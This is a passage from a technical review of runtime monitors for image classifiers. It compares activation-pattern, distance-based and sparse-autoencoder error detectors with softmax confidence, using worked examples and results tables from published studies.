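| Correct, second cluster | (0.69, 0.61), (0.79, 0.71) | 0.69 to 0.79 by 0.61 to 0.71 |
| Wrong | (0.29, 0.28), (0.39, 0.38) | 0.29 to 0.39 by 0.28 to 0.38 |

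The monitor accepts a new input at (0.14, 0.13) because it lies only in a box of correct decisions. It rejects one at (0.58, 0.56), which lies in no box. If an input lies in both a box of correct decisions and a box of wrong ones, the monitor labels it uncertain. A single box around all four correct samples would also have contained both wrong ones, so the monitor would have labeled any input near them uncertain.

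The boxes must not become too small either. If each contained a single sample, the monitor would reject almost every new input. To help developers choose a size, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into equal cells and calculate the share of cells that the small boxes cover. A low share means the small boxes leave out much of the empty space.

A test of these monitors gave a digit classifier 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms, but they missed many of the clothing pictures unless the boxes were small. For most settings, few or no inputs counted as uncertain. One reason may be that there were so few wrong decisions to record. The network labelled 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves 144 errors, or about 14 for each predicted digit. A network that memorises its unusual training samples will make few mistakes on them,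 so a monitor has few examples of what its mistakes look like.

In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) also learn from both kinds of decision. Their program fits a decision tree to the neuron values or on/off states and turns its branches into rules. A rule might predict that the network is wrong whenever one neuron is below 5.0 and another is above 0.7. For a digit classifier, one example rule described 54 training errors. On images kept out of training, 80% of the decisions it flagged were errors, and these made up 30% of all errors. That precision is good, but it comes from a single rule, and the percentages are probably based on a small number of errors.

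*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) applies a similar idea to concepts that people can name. It compares a map of the concepts in a new image with stored summaries for correct and incorrect decisions that had the same label.

### Measuring distances to training samples

A monitor can also store the training samples' neuron values and measure how close a new input's values are to them, as Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. In each layer, their method finds the k training samples with the most similar values and counts how many have a label other than the one being tested. It then adds up the counts across layers and compares the total with the totals for labelled samples kept out of training.

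For example, with five neighbours in each of four layers, seven of the 20 neighbours of an input classified as a cat might not be cats. If only 3% of the held-out samples have seven or more neighbours with a label different from their own, the label "cat" has a credibility of 3%. Using several layers may reveal an unusual input that has ordinary values in the penultimate layer, but the monitor has to store and search the values of every training sample in every layer it uses.

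The distance-based score in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2019) takes account of how close the other classes are. The score is a/b, where a is the distance from the new input to the nearest training sample of the predicted class, and b is the distance from that sample to the nearest training sample of any other class. If a is 2, the score is 0.25 when b is 8, but 2 when b is 1. The same distance from the training data is therefore more suspicious where the classes are close together. Kim, Feldt and Yoo designed the score for choosing test inputs, but a monitor can calculate it for any single decision.

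### Patterns that prove a label

Matching an activation pattern can sometimes guarantee which label the network gives, as well as show that an input resembles earlier ones. Geng and colleagues used Marabou, a program that checks mathematical statements about neural networks, to prove that every input matching their 99% pattern for the digit 1 gets the label 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 ones in the test set, or 84%. Most earlier proofs cover only small changes to a known image. None of the test images was close enough to a training image for such a proof to apply.

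In the cat-and-dog classifier, an activation pattern can prove which label the network will output. The cat score exceeds the dog score by h1 + 2 × h3, so every input that turns on h1 will get the label "cat", whatever the other values. But the proof covers only the network's output. If h1 is barely on and h3 is off, the network still outputs "cat", though the photograph may well show a dog. Geng and colleagues give a real example, a test image labelled 7 that fits their pattern for 1.

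A pattern with fewer conditions covers more inputs, so *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the fewest conditions that still prove the label. The verification tools do not yet scale to the largest networks, so for these the method can only estimate such patterns, without proof.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a way to combine proofs with monitoring. The developers record the range of each neuron in a late layer, then try to prove that the remaining layers cannot produce a dangerous output as long as every neuron stays within its range. This is much easier than a proof for the whole network, but it holds only under that condition, so a monitor checks the condition for each new input. A warning means precisely that the safety proof does not apply to this decision. The argument for distrust uses the same reasoning, but there the evidence that no longer applies is a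 record of past successes.

### Networks without on/off neurons

Many transformers, the design behind most large language models and many recent image classifiers, use a function called GELU instead of ReLU. GELU is smooth and rarely outputs exactly zero, so the neurons have no natural off state.

Developers can still choose a threshold. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a 2023 method that sets it at a chosen percentile of the values. The method stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on graphics processors, so it doesn't need decision diagrams, which limit the number of neurons.

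*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) offers some evidence that on/off patterns are meaningful in transformers too. In one layer with GELU neurons, one neuron was active for 11.3% of tokens (words or parts of words) and another for 78.3%. If they were independent, both would be active for about 44,200 of 500,000 tokens, but both were active for only 18,259. Combinations therefore contain information that the separate frequencies do not, but the study's counts do not show whether unusual combinations are associated with errors.

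Gopinath and colleagues tested their rules on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. They used 400 correct and 97 incorrect decisions about cars and trucks, and recorded 263,168 values for each image from one layer of CLIP's image transformer. One rule for errors matched 21 training images, all of which were errors. On the test images, only 36% of the decisions it flagged were errors, and it flagged 8% of all errors.

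The published percentages imply a test set of 149 images with 49 errors. The rule flagged 11 images, four of which were misclassified, for a precision of 36%. This is hardly better than choosing images at random, since 33% of the test decisions were wrong. The matching rule for correct decisions had a precision of 67%, the same as the share of correct decisions in the test set. With hundreds of thousands of values and a few hundred images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that fit by chance, though Gopinath and colleagues think the rules show potential.

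Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, create on/off states by adding a second small network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the 768 values with which an image transformer summarises a picture into 7,680 new values, called features, and sets all but the 128 largest to zero. The researchers average the features over the training images of each class. For a new image, they take the features that are strongest in the predicted class on average, rescale them to add up to 1, and compare them with the class average:

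divergence = sum over features of P × log(P/Q)

P is a feature's share in the new image and Q is its share in the class average. Suppose three features have average shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An image with shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.02, while one with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.58.

Oh and colleagues found that foreign images turned on the main features of whichever class the network assigned them to, but more weakly and in different proportions than familiar images did. A monitor that records only which features are on could miss this difference. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the divergence score accepted 41% of foreign images, compared with 64% for softmax confidence. On another transformer, a distance-based method did better than the divergence score. All these tests used foreign images, so they do not show how well the score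 detects wrong labels within familiar classes.

*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but adds the typical features of the predicted class to the new image's internal values. It then measures how much the class score changes.

Other recent monitors do not store a pattern for each class. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) trains a separate network to read signals from several layers. Such a monitor can learn relationships that nobody specified, but a warning no longer guarantees that the input's pattern is missing from a stored record. *TERMon* (2026) reduces a network's activity to eight numbers and stores a trusted range for each, so that a small hardware circuit can check them. It is meant to detect persistent threats to a device, and eight numbers are unlikely to reveal a single unusual input.

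If 1% of the training cats are light-coloured and activate different features from the rest, they hardly affect the class average. A new light-coloured cat will look unusual compared with that average, even if the network has learned to classify such cats correctly. A comfort zone includes the patterns of the light-coloured training cats, so it would probably accept the new one. Cooper and colleagues' experiments with rotated objects support using a comfort zone for such inputs, since their networks reliably classified inputs with unusual activations when similar inputs had appeared in training.

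## Whether internal activations predict errors better than confidence

Activation monitors are useful if they detect errors that softmax confidence misses, or detect the same errors with fewer false alarms. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Paterson and Calinescu compared their monitors with softmax confidence. Several other groups have since compared activation scores with softmax confidence, and their results depend heavily on which errors they counted.

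### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison applies both scores to the same decisions of the same network, because some methods change how the network trains and therefore its errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) gives an example. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate confidence, had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax output over 50 runs with randomly chosen neurons switched off. But the networks trained with dropout made fewer errors, so fewer went undetected.

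To account for both effects, Jaeger and colleagues rank decisions from most to least trusted and calculate the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on. The average of these rates is the AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve), and lower is better. Suppose one of four decisions is wrong. If it ranks third, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which gives an AURC of 15%. If it ranks last, the AURC is 6%.

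Softmax confidence also needs precise arithmetic. With two classes, a lead of 20 in the class score gives a probability of about 0.999999998, which rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A lead of 25 also rounds to 1, so the two decisions rank as equally safe. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 for softmax confidence with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. An activation score with an AUROC of 0.90 would therefore outperform softmax confidence only when the confidence was calculated with 32-bit numbers.

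Researchers should report errors on familiar classes separately from errors on new classes. Suppose a network mislabels 100 of 1,000 images from familiar classes. An activation score separates these errors from the correct decisions with an AUROC of 0.60, and softmax confidence does so with 0.90. For images of new classes, which the network cannot label correctly, the AUROC is 0.95 for the activation score and 0.80 for confidence. Each score's pooled AUROC is the average of its two values, weighted by the number of errors of each kind.

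| New-class images added | AUROC of the activation score | AUROC of softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Adding 400 images from new classes makes the activation score look better than confidence, even though it is still much worse at finding errors on familiar classes. The researchers choose how many of these images to add, and a deployed classifier may receive far fewer.

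Jaeger and colleagues also point out that tests of out-of-distribution detection count every familiar image as normal, even if the network mislabels it. A monitor therefore loses points for flagging a cat image that the network mislabelled, even though the warning is useful.

### Errors that a perfect out-of-distribution detector misses

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* simulates a perfect detector, which flags every out-of-distribution image and nothing else, in 54 scenarios. The researchers used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) as familiar data. They combined each with nine other sets: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three with adversarial changes. They tested every combination with two kinds of network.

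Even in the new-class scenarios, the detector's median recall for errors was below 0.93, because it missed every error on a familiar image. Its recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images. Recall also depends on the proportion of foreign images. Suppose a network mislabels 5% of 10,000 familiar images and also receives 10,000 foreign ones. A detector that flags every foreign image and no familiar ones finds 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 foreign images, it finds 100 of 600, or 17%.

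A detector that perfectly identifies altered images can still reject many correct decisions. At one level of added brightness, a CIFAR-10 network still labelled 80% of the images correctly, so four out of five warnings about these images would be false alarms. The researchers conclude that developers should judge monitors by the errors they find. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies vision-based landing, also distinguishes between detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors.

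The researchers also compared six real monitors, two that used activations and four that used the network's outputs, including softmax confidence. Their ranking changed with the task. Outside-the-Box, which stores boxes around the neuron values of each class, clearly had the highest recall for errors, but its results on out-of-distribution detection did not show this advantage. The researchers call it the most conservative of the six, and a monitor can raise its recall by flagging more decisions.

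Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68. This supports Cheng and colleagues' choice to record only correctly classified samples. The benefit is limited because the networks make few training errors. One of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified just 127 of its 50,000 training images. Images whose wrong labels the network has memorised count as correctly classified, so they stay in the record.

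### Rare pairs of neurons

Myllyaho and colleagues studied neurons that are seldom on together, and reported results separately for errors on familiar classes and for images from new classes. They used four clothing classifiers, each trained on nine of the ten classes. Three were convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, and one was a simpler network with two hidden layers. They called a pair of neurons rare if the second neuron was on for fewer than 5% of the training images that turned on the first. They also tried limits of 1% and 0.1%.

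The table shows the number of rare pairs per test image in two of the convolutional networks, with the 5% limit.

| Class left out of training | Measure | Correct decisions | Errors on familiar classes | Images of the missing class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots | Average | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| Ankle boots | Median | 9,380 | 13,811 | 85,318 |
| Shirts | Average | 38,167 | 33,424 | 42,831 |
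| Shirts | Median | 11,702 | 11,950 | 15,506 |

The median count of rare pairs for ankle boots was nine times that for correct decisions. Errors on familiar classes differed much less from correct decisions. In the network trained without shirts, these errors had fewer rare pairs on average than correct decisions, though the difference was not statistically significant. The highest count in the ankle-boot network, 739,477, belonged to an image that the network labelled correctly.

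Shirts also stood out much less than boots. They look like pullovers and coats, which were in the network's training data, so they probably activated similar combinations of neurons. The networks' accuracies fit this explanation. The network trained without shirts correctly classified 95.6% of images from its nine classes, compared with 91.8% for the equivalent network trained without ankle boots, so shirts were probably often confused with other classes.

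Real data from the simpler network show the effect of pooling. With the 5% limit, no image had more than one rare pair. A rare pair occurred in 131 of 7,960 correct decisions, 27 of 1,040 errors on familiar classes, and 42 of 1,000 pictures of boots. If every rare pair triggered a warning, 17% of the warnings on familiar classes would flag errors, compared with an error rate of 12% across all decisions on those classes. Including the boots as errors would raise the 17% to 35%, but the monitor would still detect only 27 of the 1,040 errors on familiar classes, or 3%.

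Myllyaho and colleagues think the counts are promising for detecting gradual changes in the inputs, and suggest that some rare pairs may be more informative than others. They did not compare the counts with softmax confidence, so the small differences in counts between errors and correct decisions may only repeat information that confidence already provides.

### Distances to correct and incorrect training samples

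Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, built a monitor that also learns from training errors. For each class, it works as follows:

1. A program records the penultimate-layer values of all training images of the class and separates the images that the network labelled correctly from those it mislabelled.
2. It keeps a small, representative part of the correct images, taken from where their values are most densely packed.
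3. It measures the distances among these representatives, and from them to the mislabelled images.
4. It finds the range where the two sets of distances overlap, and sets the threshold at the average plus one standard deviation of the distances in that range.

The monitor calculates a new input's average distance to the representatives of the predicted class. If the distances in the overlap average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the monitor warns when the new input's average distance is above 7.

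This design has two weaknesses. The threshold for "cat" depends on cats that the network misclassified, but the monitor must detect other things that the network misclassifies as cats. Wu and colleagues avoid this mismatch by recording the samples that the network wrongly assigned to each class. The design also keeps only the densest part of the values, which tends to remove rare subclasses from the record and make false alarms on them more likely.

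Ferreira and colleagues measured the monitors' performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if a monitor flags every error and nothing else, and about 0 if its warnings are unrelated to the errors. They ran 38 tests on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. The table shows averages of their published results.

| Kind of test | Number of tests | SENA | Outside-the-Box | Softmax confidence |
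|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Altered images | 16 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial images | 6 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Both activation monitors beat softmax confidence by a wide margin. However, Ferreira and colleagues chose the confidence threshold that worked best on the training images. Networks usually classify those images with few errors and very high confidence, so the threshold may work badly on new images even if confidence ranks correct decisions above errors. A low Matthews coefficient could result from either a bad threshold or a bad ranking, whereas AUROC measures only the ranking. Developers could avoid much of this problem by setting the threshold on labelled images kept out of training.

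The new-class tests also pool errors on familiar images with images from new classes, and Ferreira and colleagues don't report the errors on familiar images separately. Their results are good evidence that activations help with new classes, but not that activations predict errors on familiar classes better than confidence does. On altered images, the monitors that used activations raised many more false alarms than those that used the network's outputs.

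### Familiar labels, missing subclasses and new classes

Jaeger and colleagues made a broader comparison and reported each source of error separately. They used wildlife camera photographs, medical images, house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and BREEDS, a dataset built from ImageNet. They tested networks on familiar images, corrupted images, new classes, and familiar classes with a subclass or setting missing from training. For CIFAR-100, they trained the network to recognise broad classes and left out one randomly chosen subclass of each. A missing subclass is an extreme case of a rare one, since the correct label is available but the network has no training samples from that subclass.

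The comparison for the vision transformers included the Mahalanobis distance. This score measures how far an input's internal values lie from the nearest class average, accounting for how much the values vary and how they vary together. The table gives the AURC, the average error rate among accepted decisions.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
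| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, missing subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| BREEDS, missing subclasses | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Wildlife cameras, familiar images | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Wildlife cameras, new classes | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Confidence predicted errors better than the distance did on familiar, corrupted and missing-subclass images. On the missing subclasses of CIFAR-100, its AURC was less than half that of the distance. The missing-subclass results are particularly relevant to the argument for distrusting unfamiliar activations, because the network has never seen inputs of that kind. The distance may do worse on them because it flags too many inputs that the network labels correctly despite their unusual activations.

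The distance sometimes helped with new classes, but not with those from the wildlife cameras. Jaeger and colleagues found that none of the methods they took from the literature consistently beat softmax confidence across all the tests. Either plain confidence or confidence averaged over runs with dropout was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes.

These results show that a monitor can use detailed activation values and still perform worse than a single number from the output. They do not directly measure how well comfort zones perform, because the experiments did not test stored on/off patterns.

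### Results from 2026

Newer networks and detection methods have not reversed this result. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested errors on familiar images only. The network labelled 92.9% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, leaving 708 errors. Softmax confidence detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance between an input's penultimate-layer activations and the average for its predicted class. Ji and colleagues had also found that entropy was slightly better than their density bound at detecting errors on familiar images.

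Gogulapati trained only one network, and his distance score is deliberately simple. The score has the same drawback for uncommon subclasses as other comparisons with a class average. Comparing an input with the nearest training samples could work better.

Shin and Kim (2026) tested such methods in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, comparing softmax confidence with 19 other scores on five ImageNet networks, including two transformers. They tested each network on images corrupted in 75 combinations of type and severity, on a set of difficult natural photographs, and on a set of drawings and other depictions of familiar objects. All the images belonged to classes the networks knew. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting errors.

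| Score | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| TrustScore | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| fDBD | 0.8150 | 0.8300 | 0.8106 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Distance to nearest training samples | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY (activations and confidence) | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

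TrustScore compares an input's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. The score fDBD is based on the boundaries between classes. Both predicted errors better than the distance to the nearest training samples did, but neither beat confidence on these networks. On the transformer, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.5, so errors tended to have smaller distances than correct decisions.

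CIFAR-100 was an exception. On two convolutional networks, fDBD had AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.800, compared with 0.792 and 0.787 for softmax confidence. Activation scores can therefore predict errors better than confidence on some networks, but fDBD scored as much as 0.066 lower than confidence on individual ImageNet tests. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites similarly mixed results in medical image classification, where no single score was best in every setting.

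None of the 19 scores uses a stored set of on/off patterns for each class. Shin and Kim tried representing activations with a sparse autoencoder in their own method, but this lowered the AUROC by about two percentage points compared with simpler representations. They think this was because two images of the same class could activate different features, which made the distance between them less meaningful. Monitors that compare on/off patterns could have the same problem.

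### How ordinary activations can hide an error

Activation monitors miss errors partly because different inputs can produce nearly the same neuron values. The neuron in the first section, with weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5, outputs 1 for the input pair (1, 0.5) and also for (2, 2.5). Gogulapati's network reduces each image from 3,072 numbers to 512 values in the penultimate layer, so many different images must share similar values.

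Ferreira and colleagues found that, in their training data, the neuron values of some misclassified images were closer to those of correctly classified images than the values of some correctly classified images were to one another. So no distance threshold can separate these errors from correct decisions.

If images of a crab and a lobster produce identical activations in the penultimate layer, neither confidence nor any other score calculated from that layer alone can tell them apart. Activations from an earlier layer, or from a second network that represents images differently, might still distinguish them. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method cannot detect an input whose activations are typical of the wrong class. They suggest adding information from outside those activations, such as measurements of the original image.

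Feldman and Zhang's experiment with retrained output layers suggests that memorisation can also give a rare input ordinary activations. If the memorised label is wrong, the network may give similar inputs the same wrong label, and neither confidence nor an activation monitor is likely to reveal the error. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to check the training labels and measure errors separately for inputs with few similar training images.

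### Combining activations with confidence

An activation score that predicts errors less well than confidence may still detect different errors. Softmax confidence is a single number, while the transformer that Shin and Kim tested has 768 penultimate values. Near any input, those values can change slightly in 767 independent directions with almost no effect on confidence. They may therefore contain information that confidence lacks, though much of it may be irrelevant to errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that predictions were wrong more often for atypical inputs than for typical ones at the same confidence, and they used atypicality to correct the probabilities.

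Shin and Kim designed their method, CANARY, to isolate information that confidence doesn't capture. It finds the directions in which the penultimate-layer activations of correctly classified training images vary most. These directions mostly separate the classes, which confidence already reflects, so CANARY removes the 512 strongest. For the transformer, this leaves 256 directions, in which CANARY measures the distance from the new input to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.

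The method then converts both scores to percentiles among correctly classified validation images and combines them:

trust = w × log(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × log(typicality percentile)

Suppose w is 0.9 and two images are both at the 50th percentile of confidence. If the first is at the 50th percentile of typicality and the second is at the 1st, their trust values are −0.69 and −1.08. Lowering the first image's confidence to the 32nd percentile would reduce its trust value by the same amount. Shin and Kim chose w separately for each network on validation images, and the best values ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so confidence always had most of the weight.

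The combination matched or beat confidence in 379 of 385 tests on the five main networks, and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. The gains were also small on networks whose confidence already ranked decisions well. On the ViT-B/16 transformer, the average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545, which means the combination correctly ordered eight more of every 10,000 pairs of an error and a correct decision. The average error rate among accepted decisions fell by 0.04 percentage points on that network, compared with almost one percentage point on EfficientNet-B4, where confidence predicted errors less well.

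Another experiment suggests that the gains are limited because confidence already contains most of the information about errors that comes from comparing activations with the predicted class. When Shin and Kim used the activation score alone, this comparison raised its AUROC by 5.6 percentage points over a comparison with the whole training set. When they combined the score with confidence, the advantage was only about 0.2 points. The comparison with the predicted class still mattered on difficult natural photographs, where a comparison with all classes sometimes made the combined score worse.

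CANARY may be less suitable for rare inputs. It needs at least 100 correctly classified training images in each class, which excludes very small classes unless developers change the method. If a subclass has only 50 training images, the 100th-nearest image must come from another part of the class, so a new input may look unusual even if it closely resembles all 50. In Kazanskii and Kasianov's tests, by contrast, using only the nearest image usually worked best.

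Combining scores can also make error detection worse. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images, 76 of them misclassified, to fit a formula that predicts errors from confidence, entropy and distance. Its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.923 for confidence alone. He suggests that the fitting method may be partly responsible, because it optimises the predicted probabilities rather than the ranking of decisions.

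His test of error limits shows the practical drawback. He used another 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds that should keep the error rate among accepted decisions below 5%.

| Score | Accepted decisions | Errors accepted | Rejected decisions | Errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8,482 | about 174 | 1,518 | about 534 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 8,061 | about 178 | 1,939 | about 530 |

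The combined score rejected 421 more decisions but caught slightly fewer errors. With only 250 images for choosing the threshold, neither the combined score nor distance alone could guarantee the 5% limit at the required level of statistical certainty.

Results also depend on what the combination is meant to detect. According to *VOLTA* (2026), SIRC, which adds a second score to softmax confidence, consistently matches or beats confidence alone at separating foreign images from correctly classified familiar ones. Shin and Kim found mixed results for errors on familiar classes. A version of SIRC that uses the overall size of the penultimate values lowered the AUROC on ViT-B/16 from 0.854 to 0.836. On DINOv2, a large network that learned its image features without class labels, the same version raised it from 0.852 to 0.855, slightly more than CANARY did.

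Studies of CLIP report larger benefits from additional information. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025), softmax confidence beat several out-of-distribution scores at finding errors among closely related classes, and adding a measure of similarity between images improved detection considerably. This worked with both CLIP's own image features and features from separate networks, including DINOv2, so some of the useful information can come from outside the classifier.

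*ViLU* (2025) instead trains a separate predictor on CLIP's correct and incorrect decisions. In tests on 13 image datasets, such predictors detected errors better than CLIP's ordinary confidence score. Unlike a monitor that only detects unfamiliar activations, a trained predictor can learn that a familiar combination of activations often leads to a wrong label, if its training data include enough of those errors.
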